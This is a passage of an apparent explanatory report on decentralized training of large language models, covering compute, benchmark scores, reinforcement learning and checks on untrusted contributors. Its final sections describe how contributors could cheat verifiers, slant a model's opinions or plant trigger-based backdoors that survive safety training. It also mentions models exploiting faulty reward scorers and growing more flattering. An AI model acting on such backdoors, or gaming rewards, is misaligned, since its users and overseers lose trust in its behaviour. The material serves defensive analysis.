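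But those models were much smaller, and Consilience performed poorly for the amount of computation used to train it. By the 6ND rule, it took 3.4 times as much computation as Llama-2-7B, yet Llama-2-7B scored higher on all seven of Lidin and colleagues' tests, including by 18 points on the easier of two sets of school science questions.

There are a few possible reasons. Lidin and colleagues tested a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model, from the first part of the run, which they describe as still ongoing. Developers usually finish pretraining with smaller adjustments and better text, which that checkpoint may not have had. Nous Research also used broad web text, whereas more than half of INTELLECT-1's training text came from a collection selected for educational content. The compression method could have done some damage too, although small-scale tests give little reason to think so. Without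 further runs that change one of these things at a time, nobody can say how much each mattered.

Nous Research then changed its plans. The group's *The Next Phase of Psyche* presents Consilience as a demonstration that training at this scale works over the internet, and announces a move "from provability to performance". Its Psyche network would train several models in parallel, rather than continue with one huge model, to find the best mixture of training text before the next large run. By November 2025, the Psyche Foundation had published six models of about 4 billion parameters, whose names refer to different combinations of web pages, PDFs, code and math.

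This decision was sensible because a model with a tenth of the parameters costs a tenth as much to train on the same text, so Nous Research could try ten recipes for the price of one Consilience. Large AI companies work the same way. In the same announcement, Nous Research said it had chosen to build the next version of Hermes, its line of assistants, on Seed-OSS-36B, a model from the Chinese company ByteDance, and praised that model's reasoning and use of tools. The choice suggests that Nous Research considered Seed-OSS-36B a better base than Consilience, its own model of about the same size.

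### How good Covenant-72B is

Covenant-72B is the first of these models to perform comparably to a well-known large model. It scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, against 65.6 for Llama-2-70B, which Meta released in July 2023. K2, a 65-billion-parameter model that the open research project LLM360 trained in a conventional cluster, scored 65.5. By the 6ND rule, training took 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP for Covenant-72B, 5.5 × 10²³ for K2 and 8.4 × 10²³ for Llama-2-70B.

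MMLU happens to be one of Covenant-72B's better results. Lidin and colleagues ran seven tests, and Llama-2-70B won five of them:

- On the easier science questions, Covenant-72B led by 80.9 to 79.6.
- On the harder science questions and on physical common sense, it trailed by a point or less.
- On HellaSwag, it trailed by 80.6 to 84.3.
- On WinoGrande, which asks what a pronoun refers to, it trailed by 75.9 to 80.4.
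- On OpenBookQA, another set of science questions, it trailed by 44.0 to 49.4.

Covenant-72B averaged 69.6 percent across all seven, about the same as K2 (69.3) and slightly below Llama-2-70B (71.3). It used less computation than either.

Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that these comparisons are not fully controlled, because the models differ in training text, tokenizer, recipe and number of tokens. They suspect that the data and recipe, rather than the network, explain the tests Covenant-72B lost. That may well be right, but the data and recipe may well explain the tests it won too. Covenant AI could draw on public text collections and training recipes that did not exist when Meta trained Llama 2. In the last 14 billion tokens of pretraining, it also used a richer mixture, of which about 27 percent was instructions with answers. Such material could easily add more than 1.5 points to an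 exam score. Lidin and colleagues also report small experiments in which their method beat ordinary training on the same text in some of these tests, so the method may deserve part of the credit.

To measure how much the internet connections hurt the model's performance, somebody would have to train the same 72-billion-parameter model on the same text in one datacenter, which would take about as much computing as the original run. The scores show only that a network with open entry produced a 72-billion-parameter model without obvious damage, which INTELLECT-1 and Consilience had left in doubt.

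Covenant AI also made a chat version, separately from the network, by fine-tuning the model on 14.8 billion tokens. The chat version scored 64.7 percent on following precise instructions, compared with 45.5 for K2's chat version and 40.7 for Llama-2-70B's, and it did best on competition math. But on a set of long reasoning puzzles it scored 39.7 percent, slightly below even the small Llama-2-7B.

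Pluralis-8B comes closest to having a proper control. Avraham and colleagues trained the same kind of model on the same data in a dedicated, reliable cluster for 27,000 of the 60,000 steps. The cluster's loss was slightly lower, but the two curves stayed close. Around step 40,000, many contributors left at once, and the loss recovered within a few thousand steps without intervention.

The cluster used the same compressed model design and sparse averaging as the public run, so the comparison shows the effect of unreliable nodes, which was small. It does not measure the effect of compression, but the team tested the compressed design separately, at about 1 billion parameters, and found no harm.

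Avraham and colleagues wanted to match ordinary training rather than build a leading model, so they judge Pluralis-8B by its final loss of 2.41 instead of exam scores. They measured 3.1 × 10²² FLOP for the whole run, somewhat more than the 6ND rule gives, probably because the rule ignores attention. By either figure, the run used about half as much compute as INTELLECT-1, so a high MMLU score would be surprising.

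### How many people took part

Anyone with suitable hardware could join the Covenant-72B run without asking permission. An average of 24.4 nodes submitted work in each round, and the system used contributions from an average of 16.9. Lidin and colleagues counted at least 70 participants over the entire run.

They call 70 a lower bound because they counted registered IDs, and an ID can change owners. The count could also be too high if one operator registered several IDs. Either way, there were dozens of participants, compared with more than 1,200 in BigScience, which used a single supercomputer.

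Covenant-72B was open to anyone with the required hardware, but that requirement made mass participation nearly impossible. Each node needed at least eight B200s, the equivalent of a datacenter server, which very few private individuals own. If each node had the minimum, about 135 of these chips were contributing work that counted at any given time, and a medium-sized company could rent that many. The participants were a small number of well-equipped operators, whom the network rewarded for their contributions.

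With only 17 nodes, each supplies about 6 percent of the training. When fewer nodes took part than Covenant AI had planned for, the team had to extend the training schedule to reach the intended number of tokens.

Pluralis-8B came closer to the popular image of volunteers pooling their computers. The run was open to machines with a single graphics card with at least 24 gigabytes of memory, 80 gigabytes of system memory and a 200 Mbps download connection. It excluded datacenter cards, with one exception, to show that the training could work without them. Of the 330 contributor nodes, 55 percent used RTX 4090 or RTX 5090 gaming cards.

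Avraham and colleagues capped the run at about 60 contributors at a time to limit the drift between copies of the model, and the run reached that cap within two days. During the 40 days, 612 internet addresses requested to join, and 208 of them got in at least once. The typical successful applicant spent 5.8 hours trying to join.

Many contributors to the run were probably paying a cloud provider for their machines. Half of the contributor nodes had at least 504 gigabytes of memory, which is normal for a rented server and very unusual for a gaming PC.

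The other detail is how much Pluralis did itself. It ran all 24 nodes for the first and last parts of the model, and 20 more among the contributors in the middle. The first and last parts alone made up 30 percent of the pooled computing power. If the 20 nodes in the middle were equally fast, which the reported totals suggest, the company supplied

(4,030 + 8,061 + 20 × 504) ÷ 39,749 ≈ 56 percent

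of it, in trillions of operations per second. Contributors provided a large share, but Pluralis could have trained the model alone in under twice the time.

CrowdGPT aims at a broader public and had produced much less as of 2026. According to its documentation, its first model, *Crowd-v1*, is a network of about 658 million parameters with random weights that participants can download and train together. It has not yet learned anything about language. (The documentation also gives a figure of 502 million parameters in one place, but the listed dimensions add up to 658 million.) Crowd-v1 is a thirteenth the size of Pluralis-8B.

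### The distance to other open models

Llama-2-70B was more than two and a half years old when Covenant-72B caught up with it, and other open models had improved in the meantime. In Meta's own July 2024 results for Llama 3.1, the 8-billion-parameter version scored about 67 percent on MMLU with five worked examples, and the 405-billion-parameter version scored about 85 percent. Covenant-72B's chat version scored 67.4 percent under the same conditions.

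Llama 3.1 8B does about as well on this exam as Covenant-72B, a model nine times its size, because Meta trained it on roughly 15 trillion tokens instead of 1.1 trillion. By the 6ND rule, that training took 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, only one and a half times as much as Covenant-72B's. At 2 bytes per weight, Llama 3.1 8B takes up 16 gigabytes and runs on a gaming card, while Covenant-72B needs 144 gigabytes. A community that wants a model its members can run at home would probably do better to use a budget like Covenant AI's to train a much smaller model on much more text.

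Open models from 2026 are further ahead. Trinity Large, for example, took nearly three times as much computation as Covenant-72B.

The gap is wider in use as an assistant than on benchmarks because of practical limits in the model's training. Covenant AI pretrained it on passages of 2,048 tokens, a few pages of text, and extended this to 8,192 during fine-tuning. The fine-tuning used only examples without written-out reasoning, and no reinforcement learning followed.

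## Post-training and reinforcement learning on scattered machines

Reinforcement learning, which Covenant AI left out, is easier to spread over the internet than pretraining, where every node changes the weights and the nodes have to keep combining their changes. Most of the work in reinforcement learning is generating rollouts, the trial answers that the model learns from, and nodes can do that without contacting each other. A node downloads the current weights, generates answers to its share of the prompts and uploads them. A 10,000-token answer is tens of kilobytes of text, while one of Covenant-72B's compressed pseudo-gradients is 2 gigabytes.

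Generating text also takes much less memory than training. Training a 32-billion-parameter model at 16 bytes per parameter takes about 512 gigabytes. Running the same model takes 2 bytes per parameter, or 64 gigabytes plus some working space. According to the launch announcement for *INTELLECT-2*, Prime Intellect's run with a model of this size, a machine with four RTX 3090 gaming cards was enough to contribute. Together, four of these cards have 96 gigabytes of graphics memory.

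### One step of group scoring

Prime Intellect used GRPO, a method from the Chinese company DeepSeek that scores each answer against other answers to the same prompt. Suppose a model writes four answers to a math problem and only the first is right. A program gives them rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The average reward is 0.25, and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 0.433. An answer's advantage is its distance from the average in standard deviations:

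advantage = (reward − average) ÷ standard deviation

(1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 ≈ 1.73

(0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 ≈ −0.58

Training then makes every token of the right answer more likely and every token of the three wrong answers less likely, in proportion to these numbers. The method does not score individual steps, so if the right answer includes a pointless step, training reinforces that step too, and only further examples can correct this.

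Developers scale advantages differently. In *INTELLECT-3*, a report on a later Prime Intellect model, Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues (2025) only subtract the average, which gives advantages of 0.75 and −0.25. *Experience Sharing in Mutual Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Language Models* (2026) describes a version that subtracts the group's average but measures spread across the whole batch of prompts.

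If all four answers are right, or all four are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model can't learn anything from the group. Prime Intellect discards such groups and has the nodes generate more until it has a full batch of usable ones. Hard problems can require many extra groups. For INTELLECT-2, the nodes generated 16 answers per problem. A model that solves a problem 5 percent of the time gets all 16 wrong in 44 percent of groups. If it solves the problem only 1 percent of the time, that rises to 85 percent, and the nodes have to generate almost seven groups for every one that the trainer can use.

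The rollout nodes do all this extra work, so harder tasks increase the share of the computation that scattered machines can do. Too many hard or easy problems still waste effort. *INTELLECT-2* reports that in an early test with a 7-billion-parameter model, rewards barely rose on an unfiltered set of math problems, but rose clearly once the team removed those that were too easy or too hard.

### Learning from a slightly old model

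In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, the nodes generate a batch of answers and wait while the trainer updates the weights, then the trainer waits for the next batch. Over the internet, both would also wait for downloads. Asynchronous reinforcement learning removes most of the waiting by letting nodes continue with the weights they have, so the trainer uses answers from a version of the model that is a few steps old.

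Reinforcement learning can use answers from a slightly outdated model because they still include a usable mix of right and wrong ones. Before the INTELLECT-2 run, Prime Intellect tested this on a 1.5-billion-parameter model with short contexts of 2,048 tokens. Rewards rose just as well with answers up to four training steps old as with fresh ones. The test is only weak evidence about longer delays or large models that write long answers.

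A trainer can also correct for the age of a rollout. For each token, it calculates

ρ = probability under the current weights ÷ probability under the weights that wrote it

and multiplies the token's advantage by ρ. If the old model gave a token a 10 percent chance and the current one gives it 20 percent, the token counts double, because the current model would write it twice as often. Extreme ratios make training unstable, so Senghaas and colleagues ignored tokens with a ratio below 0.5 or above 5. They needed this filter even for fresh rollouts. The software that generates text and the software that trains can assign quite different probabilities to the same token with identical weights, and this mismatch can crash a run after several days. The INTELLECT-2 team skipped the correction for age and treated each rollout as if the latest weights had written it.

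For INTELLECT-3, the nodes paused in the middle of an answer, loaded the new weights and continued generating. The system discarded any rollout generated with more than eight versions of the weights. Without these mid-answer updates, each training step took more than twice as long.

Large companies use asynchronous training too, because even in a datacenter the longest answers hold up everything else. Meta used a one-step delay for Llama 4, according to *INTELLECT-2*. *DORA* (2026), from the Chinese company Meituan, describes an asynchronous system that trained a model of about 500 billion parameters on thousands of chips. Some companies also spread the hardware across distant locations. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has trained on GPUs in three regions, according to *AuroraRL* (2026). So asynchronous training lets communities take part in reinforcement learning, but it doesn't give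 them an advantage over companies.

### INTELLECT-2

Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2 over two weeks in the spring of 2025. The company started from Alibaba's QwQ-32B, which was already a reasoning model, meaning it writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. Contributors' machines generated the rollouts. Only Prime Intellect's own cluster updated the weights, and its validators checked that the rollouts were genuine.

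After each step, the cluster had to deliver 62 gigabytes of new weights to every node. It cut the file into pieces and sent them to relay servers, which passed on the first pieces before the last had arrived. Each node downloaded mainly from the relays that had been fastest and most reliable, reassembled the file and compared its digital fingerprint with the trainer's. Delivery to all nodes took 14 minutes on average, a rate of about 590 Mbps. On a 100 Mbps home connection, the same download would take 83 minutes, almost as long as four training steps.

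Contributors could have passed the weights to each other, but Prime Intellect decided against this because it would have exposed their IP addresses to strangers. The relays, the trainer and the software that assigned work were therefore centralized, and only rollout generation was distributed and open.

In the main run, delivering a new version of the model took about 14 minutes, and the trainer had a full batch of checked answers about 29 minutes after that. The total of 43 minutes was close to the 42 minutes that two training steps took, so answers two steps old were enough to keep the trainer busy almost all the time.

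The size of the network is less clear. Epoch AI says more than 800 nodes took part and calls the run the largest decentralized reinforcement learning run as of December 2025. *INTELLECT-2* doesn't give a node count but thanks 18 contributors by name or online handle, at least one of whom seems to be an author of the paper. Both figures could be accurate if a few people ran many machines each. The contributors' rollout nodes did 4 to 4.5 times as much computation as the trainer, or roughly 80 percent of the total.

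The training set had 259,000 math problems and 26,000 programming tasks. A correct answer earned 1 and anything else 0. Programs that passed only some of their tests got nothing, so that the model would not profit from memorizing the tests it could see. Prime Intellect also wanted users to be able to set how long the model thinks, so each prompt included a target length:

reward = task reward − 0.0003 × |target length − actual length|

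The reward fell by 0.3 for an answer 1,000 tokens too long or too short, and a miss of 3,333 tokens cancelled the reward for a correct solution. The model did not learn to meet its length targets in the available training time, although the same method had worked on smaller models.

Training was also unstable. Ordinary GRPO limits how strongly an update can push the model toward a good answer, but not away from a bad one. If a token from one of the wrong answers above, with an advantage of −0.58, has become 100 times more probable since the start of the step, it enters the update with a weight of −58. Prime Intellect capped the ratio of new to old probability at 4, which reduces the weight to −2.3, and training became much more stable.

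QwQ-32B was still harder to train than a DeepSeek model built on the same Alibaba base. The team suspects that QwQ's earlier reinforcement learning made it fragile. If so, groups that add their own reinforcement learning to a company's finished model may often run into the same problem and would do better to start from a base model.

The finished model was only slightly better than the one it started from:

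| Test | QwQ-32B | INTELLECT-2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition math) | 76.6 | 78.8 | +2.2 |
| AIME 2025 (competition math) | 64.8 | 64.9 | +0.1 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 (programming) | 66.1 | 67.8 | +1.7 |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science) | 66.3 | 66.8 | +0.5 |
| IFEval (following precise instructions) | 83.4 | 81.5 | −1.9 |

AIME has 30 problems a year, so even the largest gain is only two thirds of a problem. The drop on IFEval probably came from training only on math and code.

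Rewards on the training tasks did rise significantly, so the model was learning something. Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT-2 Release* (2025) attributes the small gains to the starting model, QwQ-32B, which Alibaba had already trained extensively with reinforcement learning. This is plausible, and the test with old rollouts gives no reason to suspect the network. But Prime Intellect did not repeat the run in a single datacenter, so nobody knows how much more a centralized run would have gained.

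### Hermes 4.3, trained twice

*Introducing Hermes 4.3* compares two post-training runs that Nous Research did on ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B-Base, one centralized and one on its Psyche network, though the comparison apparently did not cover reinforcement learning. The Psyche run used 24 nodes in several datacenters and processed 144,000 tokens per second. Nous Research says the nodes exchanged all their data while they were computing, so the run was as fast as centralized training. The Psyche version also did better than the centralized version on a set of tests. Nous Research released the Psyche version as the official Hermes 4.3 and published the centralized version for researchers.

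Both versions started from the same base model, and Nous Research presents the second run as a repeat of the first. But in the second run, the nodes communicated over the internet, DisTrO replaced AdamW, and the software divided the model among chips differently. The announcement does not say whether the step size, batch size and order of the examples were the same.

The comparison had one run of each kind, so the Psyche version's lead could be due to luck or to settings that happened to suit DisTrO. Nous Research says that earlier runs gave similar results, which makes pure luck less likely. Still, it would be surprising if compressing the updates improved a model, so the comparison is better evidence for the weaker claim that scattering the work did not seriously damage a 36-billion-parameter model. None of the large pretraining runs had a comparison this full. But post-training is short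 and starts from a model that already works, so a method could pass this test and still lose quality over a trillion tokens of pretraining.

### From SYNTHETIC-2 to INTELLECT-3

Prime Intellect next used its network to generate training data. *SYNTHETIC-2 Release* (2025) describes four million worked answers that 1,253 GPUs generated over three days. At least 736 of the GPUs were H100 or H200 datacenter chips, and many others were gaming cards. The system could split the layers of the largest model used, DeepSeek-R1-0528, among several machines, so that contributors with small cards could help run it.

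SYNTHETIC-2 generated data for later training and did not train a model itself. The data included answers from DeepSeek-R1-0528 for other models to imitate. Three smaller models attempted each reinforcement learning task so that developers could pick tasks of suitable difficulty. Prime Intellect said it would next do another distributed reinforcement learning run, on the way to INTELLECT-3.

It then trained INTELLECT-3 in a single cluster of 512 H200 chips, with 400 Gbps links between servers. The work took two months, including test runs. The model has 106 billion parameters, uses 12 billion of them for each token, and started from GLM-4.5-Air-Base, a base model from Zhipu. It first learned to imitate example answers from public collections with more than 200 billion tokens, much of it reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1-0528. Reinforcement learning followed on 60 servers, with 16 for training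 and 44 for generating rollouts.

Senghaas and colleagues compared the result with GLM-4.5-Air, which is Zhipu's own post-trained version of the same base model, and with larger open models:

| Test | INTELLECT-3 | GLM-4.5-Air | GLM-4.6 | DeepSeek v3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 90.8 | 84.6 | 92.0 | 88.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 88.0 | 82.0 | 90.3 | 84.7 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 69.3 | 61.5 | 73.0 | 71.6 |
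| GPQA Diamond | 74.4 | 73.3 | 78.8 | 81.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 14.6 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 17.9 |
| MMLU-Pro | 81.9 | 73.9 | 83.1 | 84.6 |

The most informative comparison is with GLM-4.5-Air, because Prime Intellect started from the same weights as the company that made them. Its model scored six to eight points higher on math, programming and general knowledge. Prime Intellect used public data and has published its code, environments and final weights, so other groups can use the same method. Scores were still rising when the team stopped, and it later trained the model further on coding and tasks that take many steps to produce *INTELLECT-3.1*.

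The claim that INTELLECT-3 matches much larger models is less well supported. GLM-4.6 beat it on five of the six tests, and DeepSeek v3.2 beat it on four. Leading models have also improved since then. Microsoft AI (2026) reported in June that its MAI-Thinking-1 scored 97.0 percent on AIME 2025 and 87.7 percent on LiveCodeBench v6.

INTELLECT-3 is good evidence for open recipes, then, but not for decentralized training, since every chip was in one cluster. It also relied on weights from two Chinese companies, Zhipu for the base model and DeepSeek for many of the example answers. Epoch AI thinks that its success prepares the way for larger decentralized runs. The software does already separate the trainer from the rollout nodes, so the main obstacles to scattering it are download time and memory:

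106 × 10⁹ parameters × 2 bytes = 212 gigabytes

At the 590 Mbps of the INTELLECT-2 run, a node would receive new weights after about 48 minutes. Training steps took 25 minutes, so the weights would be about two steps old on arrival, well within the eight versions the team allowed. Memory is the bigger problem, because eight 24-gigabyte gaming cards have only 192 gigabytes in total. Contributors would need datacenter servers, or they would have to split the model among several machines as in SYNTHETIC-2, which slows generation. Prime Intellect announced no further distributed reinforcement learning run on its blog through June 2026.

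### Training environments

Prime Intellect (2026) argues that the hard part of making open models is now turning a base model into an agent that reliably gets work done, rather than pretraining. This is a reasonable view for a group that can download a base model like Zhipu's. Decentralized pretraining has not yet produced a base model as good.

To train agents, developers need environments, each made up of tasks, the tools and surroundings the model works with, and a program that scores its attempts. In one of the software environments for INTELLECT-3, the model gets a copy of a real project with a known bug. It can run commands and edit files for up to 200 turns, and then the project's own tests are run to check whether the bug is gone. Each attempt needs its own sealed-off virtual computer, and Prime Intellect prepared more than 20,000 of these setups.

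Good environments are scarce partly because building them takes skilled work and partly because startups sell them exclusively to a few large AI companies. Prime Intellect's *Environments Hub* (2025) announced a public site for sharing environments and warned that open models would fall further behind if environments stayed expensive and closed. Prime Intellect's *Scaling Our Open-Source Environments Program* (2025) offered contributors $100 to $500 for building simple environments and $1,000 to more than $5,000 for complex ones.

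In its first two months the program collected more than 400 environments, but Prime Intellect had reviewed only about 80 of them. The company's home page, *Own Your Intelligence*, now advertises more than 2,500. Meta and Hugging Face started a similar site in October 2025, as Hugging Face's *Building the Open Agent Ecosystem Together* (2025) announced. The quality of the environments matters more than their number, because a model will learn to exploit a faulty scoring program just as readily as it learns to solve the task.

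Scoring is simplest when a task has a checkable answer, as in all six groups of environments for INTELLECT-3 (math, code, science, logic, web research and software). Checking those answers still took some judgment. The math program compared the model's final answer with the correct one and too often rejected right answers, so Senghaas and colleagues had a small language model recheck every answer the program marked wrong.

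Many tasks have no answer key. SYNTHETIC-2 included questions from forums such as Reddit, and according to the launch announcement, Prime Intellect's *SYNTHETIC-2* (2025), only reward models, which are trained to rate answers, could score the responses. Prime Intellect collected these responses as examples for imitation and limited its reinforcement learning set to tasks that a program could check. In August 2025 it listed environments for creative writing among the "moonshot" projects it hoped somebody would build.

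A community that wants its model to be tactful with grieving people has the same difficulty. Its members could rate the answers themselves, but each INTELLECT-2 step used 4,096 answers. Rating them at one minute each would take 68 hours, for about 20 minutes of training. In practice a language model has to do most of the rating, following written instructions, and its own preferences then affect what the new model learns. Group scoring removes some of this judge's errors. If it gives every answer 0.2 points too many, the group average rises by the same amount and the advantages don't change. But if it scores flattering answers higher than others in the group, those answers get higher advantages, and training makes the model more flattering at every step.

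## Checking the work of untrusted contributors

When strangers supply the machines, some of the work they send will be wrong. A graphics card may overheat and produce incorrect results, or a node may fall several steps behind and train an outdated copy of the model. If the network pays for contributions, an operator can copy another node's update, register several times under different names, or upload random numbers and claim to have trained. Somebody may also want to damage the model or change how it behaves.

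A minority of bad nodes can ruin a training run that has no checks. *SENTINEL*, a 2026 study from Pluralis by Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, trained a 600-million-parameter model split across 128 nodes and set up a quarter of them to misbehave. When those nodes sent zeros in place of activations, the final loss was 11.76 instead of 3.82. A model that guessed at random among the roughly 128,000 tokens in Llama 3's vocabulary would have the same loss, so training had achieved nothing.

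### Gauntlet: paying for lower loss

Covenant AI checks contributions with a system called Gauntlet. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, described it after a trial run with a 1.2-billion-parameter model, and Covenant-72B used it too. Nodes called validators score the updates and choose which ones go into the model. In the trial run, a round worked like this:

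1. The validator runs fast checks on many nodes. It looks at whether each update arrived on time and in the right format. It also compares two numbers from each table of the node's weights with its own copy, and a node more than about three steps out of line fails. Each failure multiplies the node's running score, μ, by 0.75.
2. For a few randomly chosen nodes, the validator measures the model's loss on random text, applies one node's update, and measures again. The drop in loss is the node's LossScore.
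3. It repeats the measurement on text that it had assigned to that node for the round. A node that really trained on this text should improve the model more there than on random text. If so, the node gets +1, and otherwise −1, and the result goes into the running score: μ ← γμ + (1 − γ) × (±1).
4. It ranks the chosen nodes by their LossScores on random text and updates each one's long-term rating with OpenSkill, a rating system for multiplayer games. LossScores vary a lot from round to round, but the order of the nodes is more stable.
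5. It multiplies each node's rating by μ. The 15 nodes with the best results contribute equally to the update.

Suppose three nodes each have a rating of 30, and γ is 0.9. Node A did its work. Its update lowers the loss by 0.004 on random text and by 0.006 on its assigned text, so it gets +1, and its μ rises from 0.5 to

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.55

Node B copied A's update. The copy also gains 0.004 on random text, but only 0.003 on the text assigned to B, which A never trained on, so B gets −1 and its μ falls from 0.5 to 0.35. Node C uploads too late, and its μ falls from 0.2 to 0.15. Multiplying each node's μ by 30 gives final scores of 16.5 for A, 10.5 for B and 4.5 for C. To set payments, the system subtracts the lowest score from each and squares the results, which gives 144, 36 and 0. A therefore receives 80 percent of the tokens, B 20 percent and C nothing.

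Gauntlet catches copying gradually, so the copier still earns a fifth of the money in this round. In later rounds its +1s and −1s should roughly cancel, so its μ shrinks toward zero, but at this γ, μ takes about 22 evaluations to fall to a tenth of its starting value.

A node could also send an update so large that it outweighs all the others. For Covenant-72B, Lidin and colleagues scaled updates relative to their median size. If five updates have sizes of 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 50, the last makes up 93 percent of the total. If it is scaled down to the median of 1.0, it makes up about a fifth.

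The trial run suggests that these checks keep out most useless work. Its model scored within half a point of a conventionally trained one on three standard tests, although the participants may have used more text. A good score shows that an update helped the model predict text and that the node had probably trained on its assigned share, but not what else the node trained on. Lidin and colleagues also acknowledge that the system can miss some malicious behavior and that one bad update can get in before the node's score drops.

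Gauntlet works only when each node trains the whole model, because the validator has to test each update separately. For models split into stages, Dolatabadi and colleagues placed trusted verifiers between the stages. Each verifier keeps a running average of the numbers passing through and flags nodes whose output differs too much from that average. With verifiers, nodes that sent zeros did no measurable harm. The verifiers missed some subtler tampering with the corrections sent back through the model, which raised the final loss to between 3.89 and 3.99. In a test with 4 billion parameters and 176 nodes, they caught 69 percent of the bad nodes, and the loss was 3.71 instead of 3.67.

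This method needs an honest majority in every stage. If the network assigns nodes to stages at random, Dolatabadi and colleagues guarantee such a majority as long as the number of bad nodes, b, satisfies

b ≤ dp/2 − p√((d/2) ln(p/ε))

where p is the number of stages, d the number of nodes in each, and ε the accepted risk of failure. With seven stages of 15 nodes, about the size of the Pluralis-8B network, and a risk of 1 percent, the formula allows only 3 bad nodes out of 105. With 150 nodes per stage, it allows 369 out of 1,050. The formula is cautious, so a small network can probably survive more than three, but it has much less margin than a large one.

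### Psyche's witnesses

In Nous Research's Psyche network, a program on the Solana blockchain decides which node trains on which text and picks some nodes as witnesses. The witnesses confirm that the other nodes' results have arrived and send the program a compact record called a Bloom filter.

A Bloom filter is a row of bits that all start at 0. To add a result, a node runs it through several hash functions, each of which gives a position in the row, and sets the bits at those positions to 1. Suppose one result sets bits 2, 5 and 9, and another sets bits 1, 5 and 11. If a third result maps to bits 3, 5 and 9, bit 3 is still 0, so that result was definitely never added. If it maps to bits 2, 9 and 11 instead, all three are already 1, and the filter wrongly reports it as present. Nous Research accepts occasional such errors because the filters are small and fast.

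A witness record is good evidence that a node delivered something, but not that the result is correct. To check that, Nous Research wants to give two nodes the same text and compare their results. The results will never match exactly, because chips round numbers differently and each node's copy of the model is slightly different, so the network has to decide how much difference to allow. If the limit is too tight, the network will punish honest nodes, and if it is too loose, an attacker can push the model slightly in the same direction at every step. Nous Research calls a practical version of this check "still an open problem" and says somebody needs to measure how much influence such an attacker could have.

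*Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues, 2025) describes a stricter design from a project on the Bittensor blockchain network. Validators pick a node at random, rerun part of its training and compare the results, without telling the node. A node that secretly added its own text would produce different results, so this check could expose some influences that Gauntlet would reward. However, it requires extra computation and prevents nodes from trying out better training methods. Small deviations could still fall within the comparison's tolerance.

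### TOPLOC: did the stated model process this answer?

A node that contributes rollouts could save money by generating them with a smaller model. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) describes the method Prime Intellect uses to detect this.

While generating an answer, the node records the 128 largest values in the model's last layer once every 32 tokens and packs them into a 258-byte code. It uses the largest values because rounding affects them least. A validator then runs the finished answer through its own copy of the model and compares the exponents, which give each value's rough size. It rejects the answer if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ, and it also has limits for smaller differences in the values. Checking an answer this way is up to 100 times faster than generating it, because the model can process all the tokens at once.

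TOPLOC made no errors in these tests. Honest answers produced at most 28 mismatches, even when the node and the validator used different chips or software. Answers from a different model produced at least 125, and adding a hidden instruction to avoid talking about homelessness and poverty produced at least 74. But Ong and colleagues say that slight fine-tuning and minor changes to a prompt are much harder to detect.

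TOPLOC shows that the right model processed the text, but not that it generated it. A node could generate an answer with a smaller model, then run it through the full model to produce a valid code. *INTELLECT-2* therefore describes further checks. Validators look for tokens that the full model would have been unlikely to choose. They also reject answers that stop at an implausible point and fix each node's prompts in advance so that it cannot pick easy ones. Nodes that fail lose money and their place in the network.

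To save time, validators check only a random sample of files. If they check one file in ten, a node that fakes 30 files has about a 4 percent chance of escaping notice. Random checks deter people who cheat for money, since they have to cheat often to profit. They offer less protection against someone who needs only a few bad answers to get through.

These checks also can't show that a node submitted its first answer instead of choosing among several. The nodes also report the rewards for their own answers, and the paper describes checking that these rewards fall within set limits. A false reward within the limits could reinforce the wrong behavior.

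### Changes that the checks do not measure

Gauntlet, Psyche's witnesses and TOPLOC test whether nodes do honest work, and Gauntlet also tests whether an update lowers prediction error. None of them tests whether an update shifts the model's opinions or plants a hidden behavior. A node could train the model on its assigned text and also make it slightly more favorable to one political party. The change would affect predictions on few random web pages, so prediction error would still fall and Gauntlet would pay for the update. Lidin and colleagues deliberately let nodes train on extra text, which the validators cannot see, and suspect that many did so in the trial run.

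Hidden behaviors, or backdoors, are even harder to find. They appear only when a prompt contains a particular trigger, so ordinary tests can miss them, as *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) points out. The paper also reports that an attacker needs a nearly constant number of poisoned samples rather than a fixed share of the training text. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) cites earlier work in which behaviors planted during pretraining survived later fine-tuning. Companies have this problem too, since anyone can put text on the web, but in decentralized training attackers can also act more directly by joining as contributors.

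*Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues, 2026) tested this route on a 1-billion-parameter model split into four stages. The attacker controlled one middle stage and never saw the text. After the attack, the model responded safely to only 6 percent of harmful requests that contained the trigger, compared with 80 percent without the attack. The loss on ordinary text barely changed, so monitoring it would not have revealed the backdoor. After further safety training, the backdoor still worked more than 60 percent of the time. The test used one small model, and the attacker knew which layers it would receive, but the result shows that a normal loss is weak evidence that a model has no backdoor. Dolatabadi and colleagues tested their verifiers only against attacks meant to disrupt training, so it is unclear whether those verifiers would catch this one.

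Reinforcement learning is also vulnerable. *Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) trained small models that shared answers with each other. In most tests, a quarter of the participants were malicious. The honest models soon picked up the planted behaviors, because group scoring reinforces everything in a correct answer. The paper tried two defenses, checking whether the shared model could plausibly have written each token and having another language model judge every answer.

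| Planted behavior | Effect on the honest models | Token check | Judge model |
|---|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant phrase | in nearly all answers | stopped it | stopped it |
| A false sum | in about 90% of answers | failed | worked only after about 50 steps |
| Use of an untrusted code library | in over half of answers | stopped it | stopped it |
| Needlessly long answers | length more than doubled | failed | failed |

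INTELLECT-2's sampling checks resemble the token check, so they would probably stop crude insertions but miss changes that the model might plausibly have made by itself. A slant in political answers would often be such a change. A judge model could look for slant, but the one in this study also rejected about a quarter of good, honest answers. A larger judge accepted nearly all the honest answers but missed 37 percent of the answers with the planted phrase.

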